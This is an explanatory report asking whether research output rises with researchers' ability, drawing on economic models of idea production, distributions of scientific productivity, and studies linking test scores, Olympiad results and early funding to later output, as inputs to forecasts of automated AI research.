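# Does research output scale with the ability of the researchers?

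## What would it mean for research output to rise with researchers' ability?

Research output means the papers, patents, discoveries or technological improvements that research produces. Ability is what a researcher brings to the work apart from time, money, equipment and colleagues. How strongly output depends on ability now matters in practice because AI companies use AI systems to do part of their research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge a company's research workforce, which then produces still better ones. If the loop is strong enough, years of progress could fit into months. Its strength depends on how much more an AI researcher achieves as it improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a growing number of "effective researchers" to forecast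 more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress within a decade, so the result depends heavily on how a forecaster converts improvements in AI systems into a number of effective researchers.

### Three questions that discussions often merge

The question of whether research output rises with ability could be about any of three quantities. The spread is how much researchers differ in output. The individual return is how much one researcher's output would rise if only that researcher's ability rose. The field-wide return is how much a whole field would speed up if everyone's ability rose. Forecasts of AI progress need the field-wide return, but data on human scientists mostly describe the spread, because papers per author are easy to count.

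A small difference in ability can produce a large difference in output. Suppose a field has ten discoveries to make, in a fixed order, and two researchers, Ann and Ben. Each discovery takes a ten-month experiment followed by some analysis, and both researchers run the same experiment at the same time. Ann needs one month for the analysis and Ben needs a month and a quarter. Ann therefore publishes after eleven months, about a week before Ben would have finished, and both move on to the next problem. After 110 months Ann has made all ten discoveries and Ben has made none, although Ann is only 25 per cent faster at the analysis.

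If only Ben's ability doubles, his analysis takes half as long. He then finishes first every time and ends with all ten discoveries, an enormous individual return, but the field still takes 106 months to complete its list, down from 110. If both researchers' ability doubles, Ann wins every race again and the list takes 105 months, so doubling ability throughout the field saves less than five per cent of the time.

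Part of the reason is that ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two copies of a paper describing a new algorithm are worth no more than one. Ben's near-misses add nothing to the field. The rest of the reason is that the experiment takes ten months regardless of who the researcher is.

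Greater ability can also raise a field's output a lot even when its researchers all produce the same amount. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally able, and the last five discoveries are too hard for either of them. If both became able enough to make those five, the total number of discoveries the field ever makes would double, from five to ten. The spread in output between researchers is therefore poor evidence of how much the whole field would gain from greater ability.

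### More, faster and better researchers

A field can gain research labour by adding people, speeding them up or making them more able. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew much the same distinction for machines in *Superintelligence*, separating collective, speed and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. It is hard to say what a tenfold increase in quality would do, because there is no obvious way to multiply quality by ten.

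Adding researchers helps only when they can divide the work. Trammell imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Faster researchers would spend less time thinking in each round, but the tests would take just as long. Better researchers may need fewer rounds because they choose more promising improvements to test, and they may solve problems that weaker researchers would not solve, however many worked on them.

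In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland vary staff numbers, working time and researcher quality in a thought experiment about AI companies with equal computing power. "NormalCorp" resembles a future leading AI company. "SlowCorp" has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, a fiftieth of its working time and nobody above its median in quality. "AutomatedCorp" has fifty times as many staff as NormalCorp and fifty times the working time, and all its researchers are world-class. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess, based on intuition rather than measurement, is that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms about twenty times as fast as NormalCorp. They allow for steeply diminishing returns to headcount. Growing from 800 to 4,000 employees multiplies output by about three, and so does growing from 4,000 to 200,000. They also say that the quality of the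 best researchers matters more than that of the median researcher. If so, a measure of average ability may not capture the differences among top researchers that matter most to output.

### Elasticity and the idea production function

Economists use elasticities to describe how an output responds to an input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If the output equals the input raised to some power, the elasticity is that power. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

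The standard equation for the production of ideas goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that he meant it for the productivity of a whole economy and that others have since applied it to single technologies such as computer hardware. With ability as a separate input, and leaving out a constant, it reads:

dA/dt = A^φ · N^λ · q^κ

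A is the state of the technology, dA/dt the speed at which it improves, N the number of researchers and q their ability.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. In *Growth and Ideas*, Charles Jones (2004) describes a φ above zero as researchers standing on the shoulders of their predecessors, because earlier discoveries make them more productive. He compares a φ below zero to a fishing pond in which every catch makes the next one harder. When φ is between zero and one, each researcher adds more to A as A grows, but a smaller percentage of it, so steady percentage growth takes ever more research effort. Many later papers write 1 − β in place of φ.

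The parallelisation exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of researchers. When λ is below one, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls λ the stepping-on-toes parameter and attributes the shortfall to parallel researchers partly duplicating each other's work. λ can also be below one because researchers spend time catching up, as in one of the models in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026). In that model, researchers take turns at random. A researcher at the frontier of knowledge advances it one step, while one who has fallen behind spends the turn catching up. With 100 researchers the frontier moves about once in twelve turns, and with 400 about once in twenty-five. The larger community takes four times as many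 turns in a month but needs about twice as many for each step, so it advances about twice as fast. The rate of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so λ is 0.5.

The ability exponent κ (kappa) measures the field-wide return to ability, which is the percentage by which progress speeds up when every researcher's ability rises by one per cent. The symbol is specific to this report, because many models have no separate term for ability. If output scales proportionally with ability, so that doubling ability doubles output, then κ = 1.

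Models without a κ usually multiply ability by headcount to get the number of "effective researchers", q·N, then raise it to the power λ. Since (q·N)^λ is the same as q^λ · N^λ, this sets κ equal to λ without an argument for doing so. A researcher twice as able then counts as two ordinary ones, with the same loss of output those two would suffer from getting in each other's way. Chan and colleagues make this type of assumption in their supplementary model, where the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to AI capability, and they call it "potentially questionable". They add that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case the assumption understates the value of a gain in capability. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general form, in which effective AI labour is the number of AI researchers times capability raised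 to a power γ (gamma). Setting γ = 1 gives the simple q·N form, and in general κ equals γ times λ.

How much this choice matters shows up in a worked case. Take λ = 0.5, so that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.41 times as fast. Then leave the number alone and double their ability instead:

| Value of κ | Speed of progress after ability doubles | Increase in headcount with the same effect |
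|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |

The value of κ matters more for larger gains in ability. A tenfold gain speeds up progress about threefold if κ is 0.5, tenfold if κ is 1, and a hundredfold if κ is 2. These are the immediate effects at the technology's present level. How long the acceleration lasts depends on φ.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives an elasticity of this kind instead of assuming one. He starts from a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that people talk about "the marginal returns to intelligence". In Jones's model, research consists of many tasks, some of which machines perform. The immediate elasticity of progress with respect to the machines' productivity equals their share of the research budget, so it can never exceed one. If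 machines account for 30 per cent of spending, a one per cent improvement in them speeds progress up by 0.3 per cent. The ceiling of one depends partly on the model multiplying quality by quantity within each task, so that one machine that is twice as good does the work of two.

κ is also hard to interpret because ability has no natural unit. Suppose an improvement in researchers makes a field four times as fast. Then κ is 2 if the improvement counts as a doubling of ability, and 1 if it counts as a quadrupling. Neither scale is wrong, so a value of κ means little unless its author states the scale. One could call a researcher twice as able if she can replace two others. κ would then equal λ by definition, but such an exchange rate may not exist. Tadepalli thinks it implausible for AI research. It would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than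 Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### Measures of research output

Output is hard to measure too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, admit that even choosing a unit for ideas is difficult. By convention, they define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a constant percentage. Studies of individual scientists cannot use that definition, because nobody can trace a rise in productivity to each person. These studies instead count things that carry a scientist's name.

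Papers are the most common measure of research output. They are plentiful and comparable within a field, but a count gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. *National research assessment exercises* (2018), which covers the hard sciences in Italian universities, lists personal knowledge and consulting among the outputs that publications leave out. It also notes that there are no data on individuals' research hours and other resources. The number of papers per scientist therefore reflects time, money and equipment as well as ability.

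Citations roughly measure how much other scientists used a paper, but they also reflect the size of the field and how much attention the author already gets. Quantity and quality need to be considered separately. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) tests whether citations rise more than proportionally with the number of papers, whether the most productive 10% of scientists write better papers on average, and whether a scientist's best paper tends to be better the more they publish. All three analyses suggested that quantity and quality are linked.

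Patents record inventions that someone thought worth protecting, so they leave out most basic science and much software. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can change patent counts even when research has not changed. Some economists also use patents to measure research input, while others use them to measure output.

Gains in efficiency come closest to A in the equation. For AI, the usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, as judged by a standard measure of prediction error. Researchers infer such figures from models of the data, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold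 to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different stages and scales of training. Efficiency is also a poor measure of new capabilities, and Chan and colleagues find no agreed way to weigh the two kinds of improvement against each other. They add that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to better algorithms may be due to that growth instead.

Measures of the research workforce can include ability indirectly. Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, so a scientist who earns twice that average counts as two researchers. This effective number is again the product q·N, with pay as a proxy for ability.

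If a study calls researchers able because they publish a lot, its finding that able researchers publish a lot is true by definition. In the race for ten discoveries, an observer who judged ability by results would think Ann infinitely more able than Ben. Across a whole field, the observer sees only the combined effect, q^κ. A fourfold acceleration could come from a doubling of ability with κ = 2, a quadrupling with κ = 1, or a sixteenfold rise with κ = 0.5. To tell these apart, an investigator needs a measure of ability that does not depend on the research in question, such as an earlier test score for a person or a benchmark result for an AI system. The investigator also needs some way of holding time, money, equipment and colleagues constant.

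## How unequal is research output between scientists?

Most people who publish a scientific paper publish very few, while a small minority write a large share of the literature. The statistician Alfred Lotka put this into a formula in 1926. He counted the papers of chemists listed in the index *Chemical Abstracts* and the contributions of physicists listed in a set of historical tables. According to Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, he observed that the number of people who made n contributions was about 1/n² of the number who made one. If a(n) is the number of authors with exactly n papers, Lotka's law is:

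a(n) = a(1) / n²

Under this law, about 60 per cent of authors have a single paper, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to 1.64, and 1/1.64 is 0.61. The table shows the law applied to a small field in which 100 authors have written exactly one paper and nobody has written more than ten.

| Papers per author | Authors | Papers they wrote in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
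| 4 | 6 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 to 10 | 9 | 65 |

The nine most prolific of the 155 authors (6 per cent) wrote 22 per cent of the 293 papers. *Lotka's law* (Black, 2004) gives the general form as 1/n^a, where the exponent a is "often nearly 2". A larger exponent means fewer prolific authors.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, later proposed as a rule of thumb that half of all papers come from a group whose size is the square root of the number of authors. The rule fits the table badly. The square root of 155 is about 12, and the top twelve authors wrote just over a quarter of the papers. It fits real data even worse. According to figures from Ioannidis and colleagues (2014), cited in Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, about 15 million scientists published something between 1996 and 2011. Under Price's rule, about 3,900 of them would have written half of the papers. The 150,000 people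 who published in every one of those years, almost forty times as many, accounted for 40 per cent. They were the steadiest authors and not necessarily the most prolific, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

The rule fits established scientists no better. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, studied 26,876 Brazilian holders of a competitive research fellowship, all with at least ten papers. The curve they fitted to career totals implies that the top 164 people, the square root of the group, wrote about 4 per cent of the papers, and that the top 23 per cent, about 6,100 people, wrote half. Excluding everyone with fewer than ten papers makes a group look more equal, so any figure for concentration depends on who is counted.

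### How modest differences could multiply

Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, studied the staff of research laboratories, including people who published nothing, and found that some individuals published at least fifty times as fast as others. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical case from this work in which more than a third of the staff produced no paper in four years.

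Shockley's explanation does not require anyone to be fifty times better at anything. A scientist has to think of an idea, do the background research, run experiments, write up the results and get them published. The essay *Leaky Pipelines* points out that each step depends on the one before, since nobody can publish an experiment that nobody ran. A weakness at one step therefore reduces the value of strength at all the others, and output behaves like a product of skills instead of a sum:

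output = s₁ × s₂ × … × s₈

Each s is one of eight skills, measured so that the average researcher scores 1. A researcher who is 25 per cent better than average at all eight produces 1.25^8, or about 6 times the average. One who is 50 per cent better at all eight produces 1.5^8, or about 26 times the average. If output depended on the sum of the skills instead of their product, these two researchers would produce only 25 and 50 per cent more than average. Someone 25 per cent worse than average at all eight produces a tenth of the average. The researcher who is 25 per cent better therefore produces about 60 times as much as the one who is 25 per cent worse, slightly more than the difference Shockley reported.

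The model also predicts the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. The logarithm of output is therefore roughly normal, so output itself is roughly lognormal, with most people below the mean and a long tail of people far above it.

In Shockley's model, the inequality of output depends heavily on whether the same people have all eight skills. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above average in a skill is 25 per cent better at it. If the skills are independent, only about one person in 2.5 million is at least that good at all of them, and a researcher at the 90th percentile of output produces 5 times as much as one at the 10th. If the skills are perfectly correlated, the ratio is almost 100. The model can therefore produce nearly any amount of inequality,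 and testing it properly would require measuring the skills.

Improving one skill by one per cent raises a researcher's output by one per cent, while improving all eight by one per cent raises it by about eight per cent. The effect of a gain in ability therefore depends on how many of the skills it improves. As with Ann and Ben's race, if one researcher produces eight per cent more papers, the field will not necessarily advance eight per cent faster.

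A lognormal distribution of output is weak evidence for Shockley's mechanism, because other processes produce the same curve. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley sort distributions of individual output into four types and attribute the lognormal to "proportionate differentiation", in which people's accumulated output grows at different percentage rates. Cumulative advantage, in which early success brings resources and attention that lead to more success, can also produce this compounding among equally skilled people.

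### Luck and the Q factor

Scientists also differ in how often others cite their papers. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues proposed the Q model, which splits a paper's citations into a personal factor and luck:

citations = Q × p

*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes a model in which each scientist has a fixed Q, and Q is lognormally distributed across scientists. The luck factor p is drawn anew for each paper from a lognormal distribution that is the same for everyone.

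A scientist with a Q of 10 gets 10 citations for a paper with a p of 1, and a scientist with a Q of 20 gets 20. If the first scientist draws a p of 6, that paper gets 60 citations, more than most of the second scientist's papers get. An observer can therefore infer little from one paper each about who has the higher Q. Over fifty papers each, the luck in p mostly averages out and the twofold difference becomes visible.

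The evidence for the model comes from the timing and size of people's greatest successes. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) extended the analysis to other creative work, such as music and film. It found that every work in a person's career was equally likely to have the highest impact, which looks like luck. But some people's works did consistently better than other people's, and luck in each separate work cannot explain that. One-hit wonders typically have a low Q and one very high draw of p.

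Q covers anything that stays with a scientist from paper to paper, including a well-known name or a popular subject, though it is often called talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* offers an explanation without talent. In an older model, scientists cite a few randomly chosen papers and copy some of those papers' references. This model contradicts the data of Sinatra and colleagues, but an upgraded version could also explain them.

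Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, go further and assume that all scientists are equally able. In their model, the more often other scientists have cited a paper, the less likely it is that the citations will stop. This alone produces huge differences in citations. They conclude that citation counts cannot indicate scientific quality. That conclusion is too strong, because luck affects each paper separately in their model, so it does not explain why the same people keep writing highly cited papers, the pattern Q describes.

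Counts of papers have a similar problem. *One look at the rating of scientific publications and corresponding toy-model* (Klebanov, 2017) compares a model in which equally able scientists face varying chances of rejection with one in which the scientists themselves differ. The two models are mathematically identical in the general case, so they can't be distinguished with any amount of publication data.

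### Differences between fields

Part of the inequality depends on the kind of work. Abramo, D'Angelo and Soldatenkova (2017), in *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity*, measured the output of 31,532 Italian professors in 180 fields from 2009 to 2013. To score both quantity and impact, they divided each paper's citations by the average for its year and subject, multiplied by the author's share of the paper, and added up the results for each year of work. A paper with twice the average citations and four authors with equal shares adds half a point to each author's total. Italy assigns every professor to one field, so professors who published nothing also count.

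Output was unequal in every field of chemistry, where on average about two thirds of professors scored below their field's mean. Fields differed much more at the very top. Abramo and colleagues calculated the mean of each field, then the mean of everyone above it, then the mean of everyone above that second mean. In pharmaceutical chemistry, the third mean was about seven times the first, and only two of the 406 professors exceeded it. In applied technological pharmaceutics, it was three times the first, and six of 183 exceeded it. Fields differed this much even within one country and university system, so no single ratio can describe inequality in science as a whole.

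### Productivity after allowing for money and time

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, try to separate researchers' productivity from the money and time they have. They used a survey of 4,003 research-active professors in all major fields at about 150 large American universities. Only 3.3 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, but their publications and grants closely resembled those of non-respondents.

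The basis of the method is a simple equation for what each professor produces:

Y = α · B^γ · R^(1−γ)

Y is the knowledge produced, B the research budget, R the time spent on research, and γ (gamma) the weight of money relative to time, which differs between researchers. α (alpha) is productivity, or how much a researcher produces with a given amount of money and time. Suppose two researchers have the same research time and a γ of 0.5, but one has four times the budget. The larger budget should double her output. If she produces six times as much as her colleague, her productivity is three times as high.

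Nobody can observe Y directly, so Bertolotti and colleagues inferred α from what professors would give up. The survey offered each professor hypothetical deals lasting five years:

- an extra $250,000 of guaranteed research funding for a lower salary
- an extra $1 million on the same terms
- relief from all administrative duties for a lower salary
- twenty more hours of duties a month for a higher salary

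Professors named the lowest salary at which they would accept each deal. A professor who would give up a lot of pay for research money presumably expects to achieve a lot with it. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. The model separates productivity from other reasons for these answers, such as caring less about income or a different mix of money and time.

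Within broad fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile was an estimated 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The ratio fell to about 29 among researchers in the same narrower field with similar jobs, backgrounds and types of research. Salaries in the survey varied far less. Shockley's model with eight independent skills would give a ratio of 29 if a researcher one standard deviation above average in a skill were about 60 per cent better at it.

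Firms differ much less than scientists. Bertolotti and colleagues cite 90–10 ratios of 1.5 to 5 for firms, mostly in manufacturing, and say that most estimates for individual workers are similar, though they come from less complex jobs. As a closer comparison, they cite a 1968 study in which some programmers were up to ten times as fast as others at coding tasks, and they call this roughly the same scale as their own result. But the tenfold gap is between the fastest and slowest programmers, and it should be wider than the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If both figures are right, scientists differ considerably more than those programmers did.

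This α is a closer measure of ability than a count of papers, because a bigger budget or more research time does not by itself raise it. Professors with a higher α also tended to have more publications and citations, so the estimates are not just noise. Differences in α accounted for 46 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of output, or 80 per cent in a calculation that ignores how productivity and inputs vary together. Money, time and the way researchers combine them account for the rest.

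α includes several things other than ability. The equation has no term for colleagues, although a strong department can help a researcher produce more in the same hour. Bertolotti and colleagues also cannot separate a researcher's fixed capabilities from advantages accumulated over a career. A professor with a famous name and a well-run laboratory may produce more per dollar because of past success.

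The estimates also depend on professors' beliefs about themselves. If strong researchers overrate what they could do with more money and weak ones underrate it, the true ratio is below 29. The deals were hypothetical too, so nobody's salary was at stake. Bertolotti and colleagues therefore treat their figures as plausible upper bounds.

Such a spread could affect total output even if nobody's ability changed. In a simulation, Bertolotti and colleagues moved guaranteed funding and administrative duties between researchers in the same broad field, without increasing the total of either. Simulated output rose by about 160 per cent, partly because professors spent more hours on research. This estimate is an upper bound, and it adds up individual outputs without allowing for duplicated discoveries.

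### Lognormal or power law?

Lotka's law is a power law, which means that each time output doubles, the number of researchers who reach that level falls by the same factor. In a lognormal distribution that factor keeps growing, so very high output becomes rare faster. The two distributions can look almost identical over the range where most researchers fall. *Leaky Pipelines* criticizes some studies for reporting a power law without carefully comparing it with a lognormal.

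Frota and colleagues did compare a lognormal with a power law, and the lognormal fit the Brazilian paper counts much better. It also fit better than every other distribution they tried. When they generated 10,000 artificial data sets from the fitted curve, nearly half departed from a lognormal more than the real data did. The result applies to successful scientists with long careers, a more uniform group than Lotka's.

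Mixing different groups may make a power law appear. The upper part of a power law has the same shape as the whole, so Abramo and colleagues checked whether this was true of the Italian professors. It was true in only three of the eleven chemistry fields and was uncommon in other disciplines too. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas had earlier found the matching shapes that a power law would produce, but they grouped their 17.2 million authors into just 30 broad fields.

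The data do not settle which distribution fits the top 1 per cent of researchers. Bertolotti and colleagues found that productivity followed a power law among the top 20 per cent and the top 1 per cent of their sample. However, the top 1 per cent is only forty people, and a wide lognormal can look like a power law over such a short range. Zener (1970) rejected both distributions for the publication rates of 1,539 clinical chemists and preferred a version of Shockley's product in which each factor has an upper limit. On balance, the lognormal better describes most researchers within a field.

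The choice of distribution hardly matters for an average researcher, but it matters a great deal for the best. The next table compares the output that one person in a million reaches with the output that one in a thousand reaches. For the power laws, the share of people with output above x is proportional to 1/xᵏ. Bertolotti and colleagues estimated a k of about 2 to 3, while Lotka's law corresponds to a k of 1.

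| Assumed distribution | Output of the one-in-a-million researcher relative to the one-in-a-thousand |
|---|---|
| Lognormal fitted to Brazilian paper counts | 3.5 times |
| Lognormal with a 90–10 ratio of 29 | 9 times |
| Power law with k = 3 | 10 times |
| Power law with k = 2 | 32 times |
| Lotka's law | 1,000 times |

Lotka's law cannot hold this far out, because it implies that one author in a thousand writes about 600 papers and one in a million writes about 600,000. The other rows are all possible, but their estimates of how much more the rarest researchers produce than merely excellent ones differ by a factor of nine. Some of that difference arises because the Brazilian figures count papers while the American ones estimate productivity, but even for the American professors the ratio could be 9 or 32.

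The curves are even less useful for predicting the output of researchers better than any living person. Zener's version caps output. If the average researcher has half the maximum possible level of each of eight skills, nobody can produce more than 2^8, or 256, times the average, however many people enter science. A lognormal or a power law has no such cap, and we can't tell which is right from a sample of human scientists because none of them is productive enough.

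## How much of that inequality is due to ability?

Several groups of researchers have followed people into adulthood from an ability test taken in childhood or adolescence, before a first paper, grant or job could bring them any advantages. Higher scorers go on to produce more research, but the differences are far smaller than the 29-fold productivity gap that Bertolotti and colleagues estimated between similar professors. Differences in employers and junior staff explain part of the rest.

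### Test scores at thirteen

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in 1971 and plans to follow more than 5,000 people for fifty years. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes its five groups. Four consist of people who took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, in seventh grade, at about age 12 or 13. Very able children all score close to full marks on ordinary school tests. The SAT, which is meant for students several years older, is hard enough to distinguish between them. The fifth group consists of graduate students in science and engineering, whom the researchers added to check whether the findings also held for people already training as scientists.

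In 2001 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues reported on 320 people who had scored in about the top 1 in 10,000 before turning 13. They were pursuing doctorates at more than fifty times the rate of the general population. In 2016 Matthew Makel and colleagues reported on 259 equally high scorers from a separate talent search at Duke University. By age 40, 37 per cent of them had a doctorate, 9 per cent held a patent and 7.5 per cent had academic tenure. For gifted groups in general, *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* puts the rates of doctorates, publications, patents and tenure at only two to eight times those of the general population.

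Comparing researchers with the general population is not very informative, because most people never attempt research. Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow made a more useful comparison in 2008. They grouped 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1 per cent by age 13 by their highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have published a scientific paper or obtained a patent over the next 25 years. But Park and colleagues counted people with at least one paper or patent, so we can't tell from their result how many more papers the higher scorers published.

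*Improving Gifted Talent Development* reports no apparent threshold within gifted samples beyond which more aptitude stops mattering. There is plenty of room for differences within this group. The top 1 per cent begins about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the one-in-10,000 level is another 1.4 above that.

### Olympiad scores and mathematical research

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives a clearer idea of how much extra output goes with a higher score. Each country sends up to six school students to attempt six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked up the later mathematics doctorates, publications and citations of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. The table shows the differences in outcomes associated with a score one standard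 deviation higher, among people from the same country who competed in the same year.

| Later outcome | Average participant | Change with 11 more points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 11 percentage points more |
| Mathematics publications | about 3 | about a third more |
| Citations to them | about 34 | about 60% more |
| Invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 1.1 percentage points more |
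| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.3 percentage points more |

Publications and citations rose across the whole range of scores, with no sign of levelling off. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easy ones.

Many participants published no mathematics, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to every publication and citation count before taking logarithms. Going from no papers to one therefore counts as a doubling. High scorers were also much more likely to become mathematicians, so the extra third reflects both their greater likelihood of entering the field and the output of those who did. The effect of ability on someone already working as a mathematician could be smaller.

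The differences are much larger for the rarest achievements. Among people with a doctorate in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading mathematics departments. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) extended the comparison to 126 major prizes in science, mathematics and engineering. About one in 56 mathematics Olympiad gold medallists had won one of these prizes, compared with roughly one in 150 silver medallists. Caltech had the highest rate of the ten leading universities examined, at one in 862 former undergraduates.

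A small difference in typical output can produce a large difference in prizes. Suppose a group's output is lognormal, with the 29-fold ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles mentioned above, and members win a prize if their output passes a level that one in a thousand reaches. If everyone's output rises by a third, about two in a thousand pass that level, which doubles the number of prizes. Gold medallists could therefore win nearly three times as many prizes as silver medallists without being anywhere near three times as productive.

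The link between scores and prizes also varies by field. Former competitors in the mathematics Olympiad won about 13 per cent of the mathematics prizes in the sample. Those in the chemistry Olympiad won one prize, and those in the biology Olympiad won none. The biology competition only began in 1990, so its former competitors have had less time to win prizes. Success in laboratory science may also depend less on what an exam can measure.

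Agarwal and Gaule estimate that participants from low-income countries produced about 29 per cent fewer publications and received about 43 per cent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. The paper gives these gaps as 34 and 56 per cent, which are differences in logarithms. The loss of output is as large as that associated with scoring about 12 points lower, or slightly more than one standard deviation. Some of the gap may arise because participants from poorer countries had different interests, or because they trained harder for the competition and so may be less able than their scores suggest. Poorer universities and the attraction of better-paid work are other possible reasons.

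### Test scores and invention

Olympiad contestants are an extreme group, but Finland has test results for ordinary young men. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) combined census and patent records with intelligence tests from the Finnish Defence Forces. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a later version of this work found that a score in the top tenth raised the probability of becoming an inventor by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with an average of 1 per cent. High scorers were thus roughly three times as likely as the average man to become inventors, although well over 90 per cent of them never did.

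In the 2016 draft, a man's own education accounted for 81.7 per cent of the variation in inventing that the statistical model explained, and his test score for 16.8 per cent. This probably understates the role of ability, because if able people stay in education longer and that education helps them invent, part of ability's effect is counted as education's. But education also depends on family. In *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues found that among 1.45 million Finns, the link between parents' income and a child's chance of inventing shrank greatly once they allowed for the parents' education.

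*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked 1.2 million inventors to tax records. It also used third-grade maths scores, from the age of about eight, for children who had attended public schools in New York City. The scores predicted later patenting well, and the chance of patenting rose most steeply among the highest scorers. But children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income, and differences in early scores explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. A top score in third grade raised a poor child's chances of becoming an inventor much less than a rich child's.

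Bell and colleagues also found that children who moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and that children tended to patent in the same technologies as the adults around them. General ability cannot easily explain why growing up near inventors of medical devices leads to patents in medical devices in particular. Childhood surroundings seem to influence whether able people enter research. The American and Finnish studies mostly measure who becomes an inventor, so they provide less evidence about how much more an abler inventor invents.

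### Early success and later funding

Ability might also matter less than it seems because of cumulative advantage. Two equally able scientists could end up with very different output because one was lucky at the start. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a form of cumulative advantage that he called the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

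Testing this idea requires people who differ only in early success. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies such people among recent PhDs who had applied for a Dutch grant worth €250,000. Committees ranked the applications and funded everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had nearly identical scores, so which of them won was close to random.

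The narrow winners did much better afterwards. Of those ranked first or second above the line, 26 per cent went on to win a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of those ranked first or second below it. One reason was that 59 per cent of the winners applied for the later grant, but only 40 per cent of the losers did. Among applicants, about 44 per cent of the winners and 25 per cent of the losers succeeded. After eight years the winners had received about €180,000 more in funding than the losers, not counting the first grant. Twenty-eight per cent of the winners had become full professors, compared with 19 per cent of the losers.

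A lucky first grant brought these scientists money and status but had no visible effect on their research output. Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off in publications, citations or the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Higher-ranked applicants did better on all three measures, but the pattern was the same before and after the competition.

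Later studies found a similar pattern, although the funding advantage may be smaller than the Dutch figures suggest. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for fourteen funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20 per cent of those who won early funding won again later, while 18 per cent of those who missed out won funding later. Citations to the two groups' work after the first decision were similar. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that early grants increased research income but otherwise made no difference to academic output overall, though women who won a grant gained citations.

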